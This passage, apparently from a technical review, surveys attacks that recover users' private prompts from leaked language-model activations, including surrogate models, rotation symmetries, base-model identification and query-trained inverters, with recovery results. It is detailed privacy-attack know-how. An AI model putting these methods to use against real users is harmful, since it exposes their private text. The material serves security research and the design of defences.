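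Whether one mistake ruins the rest of the recovered prompt depends on how strongly activations respond to earlier words. After the first layer, that response is weak, as Luo, Yu and Xiao found when they changed "dog" to "cat". An attacker at an early layer could therefore confuse two animals and still read the rest of the sentence. Activations at deeper layers contain more of the context, so there is more reason to expect errors to spread. Luo, Yu and Xiao raise the same concern about inverters that generate the recovered text one token at a time, and they designed their attacks to treat positions separately.

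### Identical outputs, different activations

A surrogate can answer every prompt exactly as the target does and still have different activations, because of a symmetry in how language models are built.

Each layer of a model reads a vector at each position, called the residual stream, and adds its result to it. The activation after a layer is the value of this vector at that point. An orthogonal matrix Q rotates or reflects vectors without changing their lengths or the angles between them, and multiplying by its transpose Qᵀ undoes the change. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) proves that anyone with the weights can multiply the entire residual stream by Q and adjust the neighbouring weights so that the outputs stay exactly the same, a property the paper calls computational invariance.

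To see how it works, write the activations as rows of a matrix X. The proof follows X through the model:

1. Multiplying the embedding table by Q makes the model start with XQ instead of X.
2. Before each block, the model rescales every vector to a standard length, a step called RMSNorm. Rotation doesn't change lengths, so rescaling and then rotating gives the same result as rotating and then rescaling.
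3. Each block begins by multiplying its input by a matrix W_in. Replacing this with QᵀW_in cancels the rotation, because XQQᵀW_in = XW_in. Everything inside the block, including the attention step, then runs on the same numbers as before.
4. Each block ends by multiplying by a matrix W_out. Replacing this with W_outQ rotates the block's result Z to ZQ, and adding it to the residual stream gives XQ + ZQ = (X + Z)Q.
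5. At the end, replacing the matrix that produces the vocabulary scores, W_head, with QᵀW_head cancels the rotation one last time.

After every prompt, each token's score is the same in both models, but every activation between blocks differs by the rotation Q. *ARO* (2026), a paper on training methods, stresses that the same rotation must apply to the embeddings, all the layers and the final matrix, because they share one residual stream.

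Some models, including GPT-2, use LayerNorm instead, which also subtracts the average of each vector's entries. This breaks the symmetry because, as *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains, subtracting the average singles out the direction in which all entries are equal. Ashkboos and colleagues restore the symmetry by moving the subtraction and the learned scaling factors into the adjacent weight matrices, which turns LayerNorm into RMSNorm without changing the model's outputs.

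Engineers already use this symmetry to compress models. Ashkboos and colleagues rotate a model so that its least important directions come last, then delete them. This removed up to 25% of the parameters of Llama-2 70B while preserving 99% of its performance on tasks without worked examples. *QuaRot* (2024) rotates models to make them easier to compress to 4 bits. A company that compressed a public model in either way could therefore end up with activations that the public weights no longer reproduce, even though the model's answers barely change.

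An attacker therefore can't learn which rotation the target uses from its outputs, however many they observe. Specifying a rotation in 4,096 dimensions takes about 8.4 million numbers. If the target used a random rotation, each of its activations would be almost perpendicular to the surrogate's version, and the distance between them would be about 1.4 times the activation's length. The surrogate would then be useless for direct comparison. But Δ would not change, because rotation preserves distances, and an attacker who had the rotated weights could recover the prompt just as easily.

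### A worked example

Take a model with only three tokens, A, B and C, and activations of two numbers each. In the attacker's surrogate, they are

A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1), C = (−1, 0)

The target gives the same outputs, but its residual stream has turned by 90 degrees, which sends each point (x, y) to (−y, x). Its activations are therefore

A = (0, 1), B = (−1, 0), C = (0, −1)

The user types "A B". The attacker sees (0, 1) and (−1, 0), compares them with the surrogate's activations, and recovers "B C". Both matches are exact, which would confirm the tokens if the attacker had the right weights, but here both tokens are wrong. The attacker would notice a problem only if the user typed C, because its activation, (0, −1), matches no token in the surrogate.

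Now suppose the attacker learns that the target gives (0, 1) for A and (−1, 0) for B. Every point (x, y) is x times the surrogate's A plus y times its B, so a linear map must send it to

x(0, 1) + y(−1, 0) = (−y, x)

Two labelled examples determine the whole map, so the attacker can work out that C becomes (0, −1) without having seen the target process it.

The two examples have to be independent. A and C would not be enough, because in both models C's activation is A's with the signs reversed, so the second example adds no information. If the map were known to be a pure rotation, one example would be enough in two dimensions, because it would fix the angle.

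In d dimensions, d independent pairs of activations determine any linear map. To find the map M from the surrogate's activations to the target's, the attacker runs known texts through the surrogate and puts d of the resulting activations in the rows of a matrix X, with the target's activations for the same positions in the rows of Y. Then XM = Y, so M = X⁻¹Y, and M⁻¹ converts any leaked activation to the surrogate's coordinates, where the attacker can use the methods for known weights. For a model with 4,096-dimensional activations, this takes 4,096 token positions, or about 3,000 words of English.

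The count of d pairs assumes an exact linear relationship and perfectly measured activations. Real activations vary a lot in some directions and very little in others, which is why *SliceGPT* can delete directions with little loss in performance. A set of exactly d pairs may therefore be close to linearly dependent, and small errors in Y would then become large errors in M, so an attacker would want more than d pairs.

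### Whether real models differ by a rotation

A rotated copy of a known model satisfies the linear relationship exactly. Two separately trained models are not guaranteed to satisfy it, but some evidence suggests they come close. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) compared nine versions of Pythia-70m, a small open model with 70 million parameters, each trained from a different random start.

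McCann used sparse autoencoders, which break activations into simpler features and then rebuild them. An autoencoder fitted to one version of a model reconstructed another version's activations less accurately than guessing their average would. McCann then used one batch of activations to find the rotation that best lined up the two versions. When this rotation was applied first, the autoencoder explained almost as much of the variation as it did on its own model, falling short by at most 0.025 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The rotations were about as far from no rotation as randomly chosen ones would be.

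If this held for large models, a separately trained surrogate would be useless on its own but quite useful with a modest amount of paired data. But the study is a single-author preprint on very small models, and McCann notes that nobody has repeated the test on a model with 10 billion parameters or more. The versions also had the same design, which an attacker might not be able to match. The study did not measure token recovery, and a rotation that fits well on average could still leave errors above Δ/2 for tokens with similar activations.

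### When unlabelled activations resemble a cipher

An attacker may have many activations from the target model but no matching text for any of them. If the activations are the inputs to a Llama model's first layer, recovering the text is the same problem as breaking a substitution cipher, in which each letter always becomes the same symbol. Llama models handle word order inside the attention step, so every "the" enters the first layer as the same vector. Without the embedding table, the attacker sees a text written in unknown symbols, one for each distinct token.

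Codebreakers attack such ciphers by counting how often each symbol appears. In the Wikipedia text that Politis and Pappas used, the most common token would appear about 264 times in a sample of 10,000, and the attacker could guess what it was. The attacker could then make further guesses from pairs of symbols that often occur together. In *Towards Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference via Covariant Obfuscation*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) designed a defence in which the user secretly shuffles the vocabulary. They list a server that records token frequencies over time as one of the threats the defence must withstand.

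Decoding by counting symbols takes a lot of text, because a language model's vocabulary has tens of thousands of symbols instead of 26 letters. No word repeats in "Please send the results to Dana by noon", so its pattern fits any other sentence of eight different words. Even in a large sample, rare words, including most names, would be the last to be identified.

Vectors offer clues that arbitrary symbols don't. In *Privacy from Symmetry*, Yukhimchuk, Shulga and colleagues (2026) propose a secret rotation as a defence, but point out that it leaves the vectors' lengths, the distances between them and the pattern of repeated tokens visible. An attacker who knows the original embedding table could look for a token whose vector has the right length. They say the rotation turns recovery into a problem of finding the right coordinates but doesn't make it impossible, and they warn that known text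 could make attacks stronger.

The comparison with a cipher gets weaker once the vectors have passed through a layer, which adds information about earlier words to each vector. The same token then gives a different vector almost every time, so the attacker must work out which vectors come from the same token before counting repeats. This is often feasible at early layers, because activations there cluster by the token at their own position. Luo, Yu and Xiao found that early layers leaked more than later ones, and attribute the difference mainly to how the activations are distributed.

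Measurements by Nikolaou and colleagues illustrate the effect of context. They took 10,000 different 50-token openings from Wikipedia and ended each with the same words, "Complete this: The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy". In Llama-3.1-8B, the final token had a different activation for each opening, even after the first layer. The two closest activations were 0.046 apart after that layer, 0.733 apart halfway through and 6.227 apart after the last. Distances between activations tend to grow with depth anyway, so not all of this increase is due to context.

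Vectors still repeat in deep layers when two prompts begin with the same text, such as a company's standard instructions to its chatbot. They match, apart from rounding, until the first token that differs, so the attacker can tell how long the shared opening is but cannot read it. If the company's instructions became public, these vectors would give the attacker one labelled example per token.

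## Using a public base model in place of the secret one

An attacker who can't get the target model's weights may still be able to download similar ones. Because training a large model from scratch is expensive, Dong and colleagues think a secret model is likely to be a derived model, which a company makes by training a public model further or merging it with others. The company can keep the new weights secret, but anyone can run the public base model. How much the base model helps an attacker depends on how much its activations differ from the derived model's.

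### Why a derived model keeps its base's coordinates

Two models that start from different random weights can end up with activations in unrelated coordinates, as McCann found with the nine versions of Pythia. Fine-tuning instead starts from the base model's weights, which already fix a set of coordinates, and usually changes each weight only slightly.

Fine-tuning also has no tendency to rotate those coordinates. Rotating the whole residual stream and adjusting the neighbouring weights leaves a model's outputs unchanged, so it leaves the training loss L unchanged too. Write θ(t) for the weights after a rotation by angle t. Since L(θ(t)) is the same for every t, its slope at t = 0 must be zero:

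∇L(θ) · θ′(0) = 0

Here θ′(0) is the direction in which the weights would move if the model only rotated. A step of gradient descent moves the weights along −∇L(θ), which is perpendicular to that direction, so training doesn't push the model towards a rotation. Many steps could still add up to some rotation, and the argument isn't exact for Adam, which rescales each weight's gradient separately.

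Adapters constrain the coordinates even more. A developer trains an adapter, which is a set of small extra matrices, while freezing the original weights, usually including the embedding table. The frozen layers work properly only on activations in the original coordinates, so the adapter has to preserve them. Merging often means averaging the weights of several models entry by entry, which makes sense only if the models already share coordinates.

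The exception is a company that has rotated its model to compress it, as with *SliceGPT* or *QuaRot*. Otherwise, an attacker can treat the target's activation for a text x as the base model's activation plus a change:

F_target(x) = F_base(x) + e(x)

This makes the base model a surrogate with error e(x). A token-by-token search will succeed if that error is less than half the smallest gap between candidates. Small changes to the weights plausibly produce small errors, but the errors must be measured to know whether they are small enough.

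### Finding out which base model it is

Some companies announce which public model they built on. When the target's owner hasn't, Dong and colleagues identify the base from the activations, using one autoencoder for each public model the attacker knows. An autoencoder compresses its input and then rebuilds it, much more accurately when the input resembles its training data.

The attacker runs a set of texts through each candidate public model and trains a separate autoencoder on each model's activations. It then runs the same texts through the target model and feeds those activations to every autoencoder. If the lowest reconstruction error is below a threshold, the attacker takes the model whose autoencoder produced it as the base. Otherwise, the attacker concludes that the target doesn't come from any of the candidates.

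Dong and colleagues tested this on 75 fine-tuned models, 70 merged models and 56 adapters derived from Llama-3, most of them downloaded from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. They compared these with 13 models that don't derive from Llama-3, using 500 texts from NoRobots, a general collection of instructions. At each of the three layers they tested, most derivatives had errors in a different range from the independent models. A few derivatives looked independent, which the team attributed to misleading model names on Hugging Face. When they added derivatives of Llama-2 and Qwen2.5 and used three autoencoders together, the method identified the base model almost perfectly.

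Thirteen independent models are too few to show that false matches are rare. Even if the method rejected all 13, its true rate of false matches could be as high as about 20%. Some models are also easy to tell apart. Activations have 3,584 entries in the Qwen2.5 model and 4,096 in Llama-3, so an attacker could distinguish these two by counting entries. Llama-2 and Llama-3 are a better test because the versions in the study have the same width and number of layers.

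McCann's results suggest that the method would also reject a model with Llama-3's architecture trained from a different random start. An attacker would want that rejection, since the model's activations would be in different coordinates. The method would probably also reject a rotated copy of Llama-3, even though the attacker would need only the rotation to use the public weights.

In Dong and colleagues' description, identification requires query access because the attacker chooses the texts. But an autoencoder needs only activations, so an attacker could try it on the leaked activations. The error might then be higher just because the victim's texts differ from those used in training.

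### Training a surrogate

Once the attacker knows the base, it can use query access to train the base model to imitate the target. The attacker runs its own texts x₁, x₂, … through the target and adjusts the base model's weights to reduce the distance between the two models' activations at the leaked layer:

‖F_surrogate(xᵢ) − F_target(xᵢ)‖

The attacker can then run a white-box attack on the surrogate. Dong and colleagues used Token Basis Selection, their gradient attack for deeper layers, on activations from layer 16 of 32. They trained the surrogate on three passes through NoRobots, a dataset of about 9,500 texts. They used QLoRA, a memory-saving form of training that adds small matrices to a compressed copy of the model.

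Dong and colleagues attacked two models and treated the weights of both as secret. One was Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B, which its developer fine-tuned from Llama-3 on medical instructions. The other was Llama-3.1, which they describe as Llama-3 with further training for longer texts and more languages. In both cases, the attacker had Llama-3's public weights but not the target's. The table gives token F1 on mental-health questions and coding problems.

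| Weights used in the attack | Target | Mental health | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target's own | Llama-3 | 90.6 | 76.2 |
| Llama-3, unchanged | Medical model | 32.1 | 18.6 |
| Llama-3, unchanged | Llama-3.1 | 27.5 | 15.6 |
| Surrogate trained from Llama-3 | Medical model | 43.4 | 29.6 |
| Surrogate trained from Llama-3 | Llama-3.1 | 30.8 | 16.7 |

Token Basis Selection returns one token per position, so an F1 of 43.4 means more than half of the tokens are wrong. Without surrogate training, about two-thirds are wrong for the medical model and nearly three-quarters for Llama-3.1.

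The rows aren't perfectly comparable. The top row comes from the 25 longest prompts in each collection. For the surrogate experiments, Dong and colleagues name the same collections but don't say in their description of the results which prompts they used. The target also changes between rows. A cleaner comparison would attack the medical model with its own weights and then with Llama-3's. Every score in the table does use squared distance and the same step size. The table therefore omits Llama-3's best score on mental-health questions, 97.9, because that run measured the mismatch by the angle between activations.

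Different prompts probably can't explain a drop of 47 points or more on the mental-health questions. With known weights, the lowest score Dong and colleagues report for this attack at layer 16 with the same step size is about 72, on coding problems. On short general prompts at layer 16 of Llama-2, the score was 69.1. Both scores are far above any the attack achieved with the wrong weights.

Surrogate training clearly helped with the medical model, raising F1 by 11.2 and 11.0 points on the two kinds of prompt. Dong and colleagues say it helped less on coding, but those gains are nearly equal, and the claim holds only on some of their other measures. For Llama-3.1, it is unclear whether training the surrogate helped. F1 rose by 3.2 points on mental-health questions, where the two scores have standard errors of about 1.9 and 1.0, and by 1.1 points on coding.

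Dong and colleagues also conclude that the further training behind Llama-3.1 protects prompts better than ordinary fine-tuning does. But they tested only one example of each, and which one protects better depends on the settings. With Llama-3 unchanged and a step size five times as large, the attack did better on Llama-3.1 (22.1) than on the medical model (17.9).

An attacker who has only the base model is limited to the scores for unchanged Llama-3, because the higher scores also require query access. In this experiment, keeping the weights secret therefore looks quite effective against an attacker without query access.

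### A much smaller loss on GPT-2

Politis and Pappas asked nearly the same question in October 2026 and got a very different answer. They fine-tuned ten copies of GPT-2, each with a different random seed, on 128 Wikipedia passages of 32 tokens each. They split each twelve-layer model after its third or sixth layer and attacked the activations crossing the split.

The attacker had the public GPT-2's embedding table and layers up to the split in one condition, and the client's fine-tuned versions of them in the other. It never had the server's layers, which come after the point where the activations leak. Both conditions used the same activations, passages and attack, so this comparison isolates the effect of the weights better than Dong and colleagues' does.

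The attack has three steps, as Politis and Pappas explain in *What Gradients Add to Text Leakage in Split Language Models* (2026), a companion paper on the same experiment:

1. The attacker runs 32 public passages through its copy of the layers and fits a linear map from each activation to the embedding of its token.
2. It applies this map to each leaked activation and lists the 32 tokens whose embeddings are closest to the result.
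3. It builds the text from left to right, always keeping the two best partial texts. To compare them, it runs each through its copy of the layers and measures how closely the resulting activations match the leaked ones.

At layer six, the attack recovered 94.20% of tokens with the public layers and 94.81% with the client's fine-tuned layers, so an attacker with only public weights recovered almost as much of the text as one who had stolen the client's.

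Using the fine-tuned layers improved exact match more, from 13.71% to 20.23% at layer six and from 43.13% to 51.41% at layer three. Many passages had only one or two errors, so correcting a few tokens turned many of them into exact matches. A disproportionate share of the errors came at the start. With the public layers at layer six, the first token was wrong in 2,408 of 5,120 reconstructions, and these errors made up about a quarter of all wrong tokens. In 820 of those cases, the recovered token differed from the true one only by a leading space, which a reader wouldn't notice.

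The 0.61-point difference in token recovery understates how much the right weights help, because this attack can't recover a token outside its list of 32, whatever weights it uses. Even with the fine-tuned layers, it missed 5.19% of tokens, while SipIt missed only 1.86% with the same layers. Attacks without such a list better show how much the wrong weights reduce recovery.

Politis and Pappas ran two such attacks on the same models and passages. One was SipIt, limited to 128 adjustment steps per token. The other was a version of BiSR (bidirectional semi-white-box reconstruction), an attack that Chen, Qin and colleagues published in 2024 against clients who fine-tune a split model. "Semi-white-box" means that the attacker has the pretrained weights of the client's layers but not the fine-tuned ones, and "bidirectional" means that the attack uses both the activations the client sends and the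 training gradients it gets back. The attacker trains an inverter on public text to make a first guess, then adjusts the guess to match the gradients and activations. The 2024 setup cuts GPT-2-large in two places, with activations leaking at one cut and gradients at the other. Politis and Pappas adapted the attack to a single cut where both leak.

The table shows token recovery in percent.

| Attack | Layer 3, public weights | Layer 3, fine-tuned weights | Layer 6, public weights | Layer 6, fine-tuned weights |
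|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate list | 97.39 | 97.81 | 94.20 | 94.81 |
| SipIt | 97.45 | 98.89 | 95.25 | 98.14 |
| Adapted BiSR | 96.16 | 97.79 | 93.21 | 98.25 |

At layer six, token recovery fell by 2.9 points for SipIt and 5.0 for BiSR when they used the public weights instead of the fine-tuned ones. BiSR made almost four times as many errors. Every attack still recovered at least 93% of tokens without using any of the client's own weights. In comparison, Token Basis Selection reached an F1 of at most 43.4 against Dong and colleagues' two secret targets.

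### Why the losses are so different

One possible reason is the amount of fine-tuning. The 128 passages total only 4,096 tokens, and the developer of a medical model presumably used far more. The same three attacks might do much worse against a GPT-2 fine-tuned on millions of tokens.

Politis and Pappas have some evidence on this from a simpler attack, which applies the linear map from public weights and takes the nearest token without any search. In a separate set of runs at layer six, its score fell by only about four percentage points when training was five times as long, from 63.0 above its guessing baseline with 20 steps to 58.9 with 100. In runs of 500 steps, the same kind of attack recovered about 81% of tokens, but those runs had a different guessing baseline, so they can't be compared directly with the shorter ones. GPT-2's activations evidently didn't move far in a few hundred steps.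 Commercial fine-tuning can be much longer, so this doesn't rule out the explanation.

Every attack in the table above lost more from using public weights at layer six than at layer three, as expected if a surrogate's errors grow with depth. Both studies attacked the middle of the model, which is layer six in GPT-2 but layer 16 in Llama-3. Two measurements on GPT-2 are too few to predict how fast the loss would grow over another ten layers, particularly in a larger model.

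The method of search probably matters as well. Token Basis Selection adjusts vectors that can take values between those of real tokens, which makes it vulnerable to small errors in the surrogate. Suppose the true input vectors are w, and the surrogate's activations differ from the target's by a small error e. The search looks for vectors v that give the leaked activations when run through the surrogate. Close to w, the solution satisfies

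J(v − w) ≈ −e

where J is the matrix that describes how the activations respond to small changes in the input. If J shrinks changes in some direction to a hundredth of their size, an error of only 0.01 in the corresponding direction of the activations moves the recovered input by 1. The search may then match the leaked activations very closely with vectors that are nowhere near the right tokens. When the weights are exactly right, e is zero and the problem disappears.

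A search over real tokens can't go wrong in this way, because it picks the right token as long as that token's activation is still the closest. Token Basis Selection has another problem when the attacker has trained a surrogate. Training makes the surrogate match the target on real text, but Token Basis Selection passes through combinations of numbers that don't correspond to any text, where the surrogate may be a poor match.

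Another result from Dong and colleagues fits this explanation. The team had two ways of choosing the perpendicular directions that Token Basis Selection uses. With known weights, one choice raised F1 on mental-health questions from 90.6 to 93.3. With a secret target, the same choice gave an F1 of only 14.8 for the medical model and 19.3 for Llama-3.1. The team attributes these low scores to differences between the models' input embeddings. Evidently, a technique that improves the attack with known weights can also make it more sensitive to errors in the weights.

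They also found that an inverter trained on Llama-3.1's activations could recover mental-health prompts from Llama-3's with an F1 of 78.6. The two models' activations must therefore be similar enough to preserve most of the information about individual tokens. Since the surrogate attack's F1 was only about 30 despite this similarity, much of the loss in accuracy probably comes from the search.

The GPT-2 results support the same conclusion, though less clearly. BiSR, which refines its guess by adjusting continuous vectors, lost more at layer six than SipIt, which tests real tokens as it goes. However, BiSR also used the training gradients, and the attacks had different computing budgets. A loss of five points is much smaller than the loss on Llama-3, so a continuous search doesn't always fail when the weights are slightly wrong.

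Politis and Pappas also show that a continuous search can fail at deep layers even when the attacker has the right weights. The client compressed each activation from 768 numbers to between 64 and 256, and the attacker knew the compressor. Using the client's fine-tuned layers, the attacker recovered 67.7% of tokens at layer two and 23.5% at layer eleven. In a related test using public layers, the attacker recovered 68.6% and 19.7%. The two tests used different stages of training, but in these results the layer mattered far more than whose weights the attacker had.

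The studies so far don't show how much of the drop in scores on Llama-3 comes from heavier fine-tuning, greater depth or the search. Running a token-by-token attack on the medical model with Llama-3's public weights would do much to settle this. If that attack recovered most of the prompt, the low scores would reflect the limits of Token Basis Selection more than the protection that secret weights provide.

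### A better search on larger models

*From Prompts to Responses* (Gu, Ye and Liu, June 2026) attacked models of up to 8 billion parameters through their public versions, with much more success. The model is split into three parts. The client keeps the head (the embedding table and the first few layers) and the tail (the last few layers and the matrix that produces vocabulary scores), and a server runs the body, which is everything in between. The two fine-tune the model together on the client's private data, and then the client uses it.

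The server is the attacker. It supplied the original model, so it has the pretrained weights of the head, body, and tail. It also has the fine-tuned body, but not the fine-tuned head or tail. It sees the activations that leave the head and those that leave the body, and it has 50 sample texts similar to the client's. Because the prompt passes through the head before reaching the body, the server has to rely mainly on the original head to reconstruct the prompt.

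The attack, PIDI, begins with a rough guess at the whole conversation. The server guesses the response by running the body's output through the original tail, and guesses the prompt with a small inverter taken from BiSR and trained on the sample texts. The server then adjusts the whole guess until the original head turns it into activations close to the leaked ones.

PIDI makes these adjustments to 50 positions at a time, from left to right, holding the earlier positions fixed. It then adjusts all positions together. This is a compromise between SipIt, which finds one token at a time, and Token Basis Selection, which changes every position at once. Gu and colleagues found that shorter blocks gave better prompts but took considerably longer.

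They scored the attack with BLEU, which measures on a scale from 0 to 1 how many short runs of words two texts share, and averaged the scores for the prompt and the response. The table gives these averages for Llama-3-8B. All four attacks had access to the same original head.

| Attack | Finance | Medicine | General |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIDI | 0.883 | 0.881 | 0.934 |
| Same starting guess, all positions adjusted together | 0.716 | 0.707 | 0.775 |
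| BiSR without training gradients | 0.610 | 0.546 | 0.323 |
| Adjustment without a starting guess | 0.312 | 0.277 | 0.002 |

BiSR had no training gradients to work with because the client was only using the model, not training it. BiSR and the other attacks that adjusted the whole text at once scored lower as the text got longer, while PIDI's scores stayed fairly steady. Working in blocks helped less on short texts and smaller models. With medical prompts on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, adjusting all positions together scored slightly higher than working in blocks, at 0.925 against 0.901.

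The averages include the response, which may be easier to recover than the prompt. But the response can't score more than 1, so an average of 0.881 means that the prompt scored at least 0.762. PIDI's lowest average on any model and dataset was 0.801, which means that the prompt scored at least 0.602. On the same scale, Dong and colleagues' attack on the medical Llama scored 0.07 with the public weights and 0.16 with the trained surrogate.

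The two studies used different prompts and fine-tuning, and the server in Gu and colleagues' study had the advantage of a leak from near the start of the model. Even so, fine-tuning a large model in private evidently isn't enough to make it safe. The wide range of scores in the table also shows how much an attack with the wrong weights can gain from a good starting guess and a search in blocks. Token Basis Selection had neither when Dong and colleagues tried it on their surrogate, so its scores are better read as a minimum for what an attacker could recover from the middle of a derived model.

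## Learning to invert by querying the target model

An attacker with query access can train an inverter even when the company trained its model from scratch and there is no public base model to work from. The attacker runs texts of their choice through the target model, records the activations, and trains the inverter on the resulting pairs of texts and activations. They then use it to recover other people's prompts from the activations those prompts produce.

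Training adjusts the inverter G until

G(F(x)) ≈ x

for the texts x in the paired data. The attacker needs the values of F on its own texts, but not the weights behind them. SipIt, the search that Nikolaou and colleagues designed, instead has to compute F afresh for each candidate token.

An inverter also works when the target's owner has rotated the residual stream by a matrix Q, which makes a surrogate useless. The attacker's training activations are then rotated too. If an inverter for the original model would first multiply an activation a by a matrix W, an inverter for the rotated model can learn to multiply by QᵀW instead. Since aQQᵀW = aW, the later steps stay the same.

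### Reading activations one at a time

The simplest inverter looks at a single activation and names a single token. This works because the last token dominates, as in the swap of "dog" for "cat". Luo, Yu and Xiao write the activation at position i as

aᵢ = g(tᵢ) + ε(t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

where tᵢ is the token at that position, g(tᵢ) is its own contribution, and ε is a much smaller shift due to the words before it. To check this on real text, they ran Wikipedia articles through Llama-3.2 and plotted the activations for "the", "and", "one" and "which" in two dimensions, after layers 6 and 16. Each word formed its own cluster. Different contexts moved a word's activation around within its cluster, but by much less than the distance to the next one.

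Recovering a prompt then becomes a classification problem, with one class per vocabulary entry. Luo, Yu and Xiao used a plain six-layer neural network that maps an activation to a score for every token. It processes each position separately, so prompt length makes no difference and a mistake at one position can't cause another.

Inverters that generate text from left to right don't have that protection. In one test, the team trained three such inverters that differed only in their random starting weights and gave each the first three words of an image-generation prompt, "ash thorp octane". The next word should have been "photo", but one inverter produced "book" and continued with "is real at the University". The classifier avoids this by ignoring context, but that also prevents it from using grammar to correct an unlikely word.

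The attacker in this study is both a user and a server in a split-inference system like Petals. As a user, it hosts the tokenizer, the embedding table and a few early layers. As a server, it hosts a block of layers starting at layer m, so it receives the activations leaving layer m − 1 for every prompt it helps process. Any layers between the two blocks are secret. If there are none, the attacker knows F and could use the attacks for known weights. The classifier doesn't use the weights the attacker hosts, so the results should also hold for an attacker with only the tokenizer and query access. Luo, Yu and Xiao number most of their results by m, so "layer 2" means the activations that leave layer 1.

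### Plenty of queries and the right kind of text

The first of the three attackers can send unlimited queries and has sample text from the same source as the victim's prompts. On GPT-2 with Wikipedia text, it recovered 99.7% of tokens at layer 2, 99.1% at layer 20 and 94.1% after the last of the 36 layers. It also recovered more than 90% at every layer tested in Llama-3.2, Microsoft's Phi-3.5, and BERT, an older Google model that reads text in both directions. About 200 examples of each token were enough to train a good classifier.

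Recovery falls with depth because the clusters spread out and begin to overlap. The classifier can still separate tokens in the last layers, even though the clusters look completely mixed in a two-dimensional plot. Phi-3.5's activations have 3,072 dimensions, and the classifier can use the ones that the plot leaves out.

At the last layer, many of the classifier's errors are words that would fit the sentence. With Llama-3.2, it replaced "billionaire" with "millionaire" in a passage about the first billionaire basketball player. With GPT-2, it replaced a newspaper's "correspondent" with its "ambassador". Someone reading the recovered text would have no reason to suspect either word.

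### When the victim writes about something else

The second attacker can still query the model without limit but doesn't know what victims write about. Luo, Yu and Xiao trained a classifier on GPT-2's layer 32 activations for Wikipedia text, then tested it on SQuAD 2.0, a collection of questions for testing reading comprehension. Recovery fell from 98% on Wikipedia to 61% on SQuAD.

The paper attributes the drop in accuracy on SQuAD to vocabulary, since about 25% of SQuAD's tokens never appeared in the classifier's training text. This can't explain the whole drop. If the 25% counts every occurrence of a token, up to 75% of the text would still be recoverable. If it counts distinct tokens, the missing ones are probably rare and explain even less of the drop. The classifier must also have misclassified some tokens that were in its training text, presumably because they appeared in unfamiliar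 contexts.

To fill the gaps, the attacker has to make the target produce activations for the missing tokens. The attack takes a random sequence of known tokens, cuts it off at a random point, adds the missing token at the end and runs the result through the target. It does this 256 times for each missing token. The team found that the text didn't need to make sense. They had considered asking GPT-4o to write sentences with a given token at a given position, but it often put the word in the wrong place, and its tokenizer could split the word into pieces.

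The random sequences need to vary both a token's position and the words before it to cover the region where real activations fall. Using the first layer of GPT-2, the team held a token at position 100 and changed the words before it, which spread the activations along minor directions. They then held the surrounding sequence fixed and moved the token around, which stretched the cluster along its main directions.

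Adding synthetic sequences typically raised recovery on unfamiliar text by about 20 percentage points. Recovery was higher on SQuAD than on prompts for the image generator Midjourney, which use vocabulary further from Wikipedia's. On a scale where 0 means identical token frequencies and 1 means no overlap, SQuAD was 0.50 from the training text and the Midjourney prompts were 0.73.

The table shows the percentage of tokens recovered in a test closer to what an attacker would want. The classifier was trained on Wikipedia and synthetic sequences, and the victim's prompts contained names, dates and other personal details.

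| Model | Layer 2 | Middle layer | After the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 | 97.4 | 84.4 | 80.7 |
| Llama-3.2 | 92.1 | 89.5 | 81.1 |
| GPT-2 | 92.6 | 91.4 | 83.9 |
| BERT | 98.3 | 95.8 | 86.0 |

Luo, Yu and Xiao say their attacks with unlimited queries exceed 90%, but only half of these scores do. From the last layer of Llama-3.2, their attack recovered a full name and the date 07 November 1960. Vec2Text, a method for inverting sentence embeddings that they adapted for comparison, returned "January 1, 2020" for the same date. Across all the models and layers, Vec2Text and another embedding method recovered between 11% and 34% of tokens. Scoring by position heavily penalises methods that write free text, but that does not explain the wrong date.

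The attack doesn't always recover names correctly, because a tokenizer often splits them into several pieces and the attack has to get every piece right. For a SQuAD question about Philip Hardwick, it produced "Hardmann" from the last layer of Phi-3.5 and "Hardford" from the last layer of Llama-3.2.

### One query token per vocabulary entry

The third attacker has no sample text and can make very few queries. At minimum, it runs the whole vocabulary through the target model once in random order (32,064 tokens for Phi-3.5) and gets one labelled activation, called an anchor, for each token. It then processes a batch of victims' activations in three steps.

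In the first step, the attack measures the distance d from a victim's activation to the anchors for each token, and picks the nearest token. It keeps this label only if the choice is clear. To judge that, it takes the few nearest candidates and turns their distances into probabilities,

pⱼ = exp(−dⱼ/c) / Σₖ exp(−dₖ/c)

where c is a constant, and then computes their entropy, −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ, which is zero when all the probability falls on one token. The attack accepts the label if the entropy is below 0.05. With two candidates and natural logarithms, that requires a probability of about 99% on one of them. The accepted activations become new anchors.

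In the second step, the attack trains a classifier on the enlarged set of anchors, labels the activations that the classifier is confident about, and repeats with those activations as additional training data. An attacker who has captured more of the victims' activations should therefore do better. This is risky because any activation the classifier mislabels early on also becomes a training example.

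In the third step, a public language model such as GPT-2 fills the remaining gaps. For each gap, the attack considers only the five tokens with the nearest anchors and keeps the six partial texts with the highest probability under the language model.

In the first step, a single anchor quickly becomes less reliable at deeper layers. On GPT-2 with Wikipedia text, the nearest anchor was the right one for 77% of activations at layer 2, 45% at layer 10, 29% at layer 20 and 11% at layer 30. Considering the five nearest anchors raises the figure at layer 30 only to 18%, so for most tokens at that depth, the language model's options don't include the right answer.

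The next table gives token recovery in percent for all three steps together, again on Wikipedia text.

| Model | Queries per vocabulary entry | Layer 2 | Middle layer | After the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 | 1 | 92.1 | 40.4 | 13.9 |
| Phi-3.5 | 16 | 99.98 | 59.6 | 30.6 |
| Llama-3.2 | 1 | 87.5 | 51.2 | 12.7 |
| Llama-3.2 | 16 | 95.0 | 70.1 | 33.4 |

Luo, Yu and Xiao consider 40% enough to tell what a prompt is about. By that standard, one query token per vocabulary entry is more than enough for early layers and barely enough for middle layers, but even sixteen per entry are too few at the end of the model.

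In deep layers, the classifier accounts for most of the improvement over using nearest anchors alone. With eight queries per vocabulary entry on GPT-2, nearest anchors alone recovered 24.6% of tokens at layer 29. Adding the classifier raised this to 51.7%, and then adding the language model raised it to 58.6%. At layer 2, nearest anchors alone recovered 97.6%.

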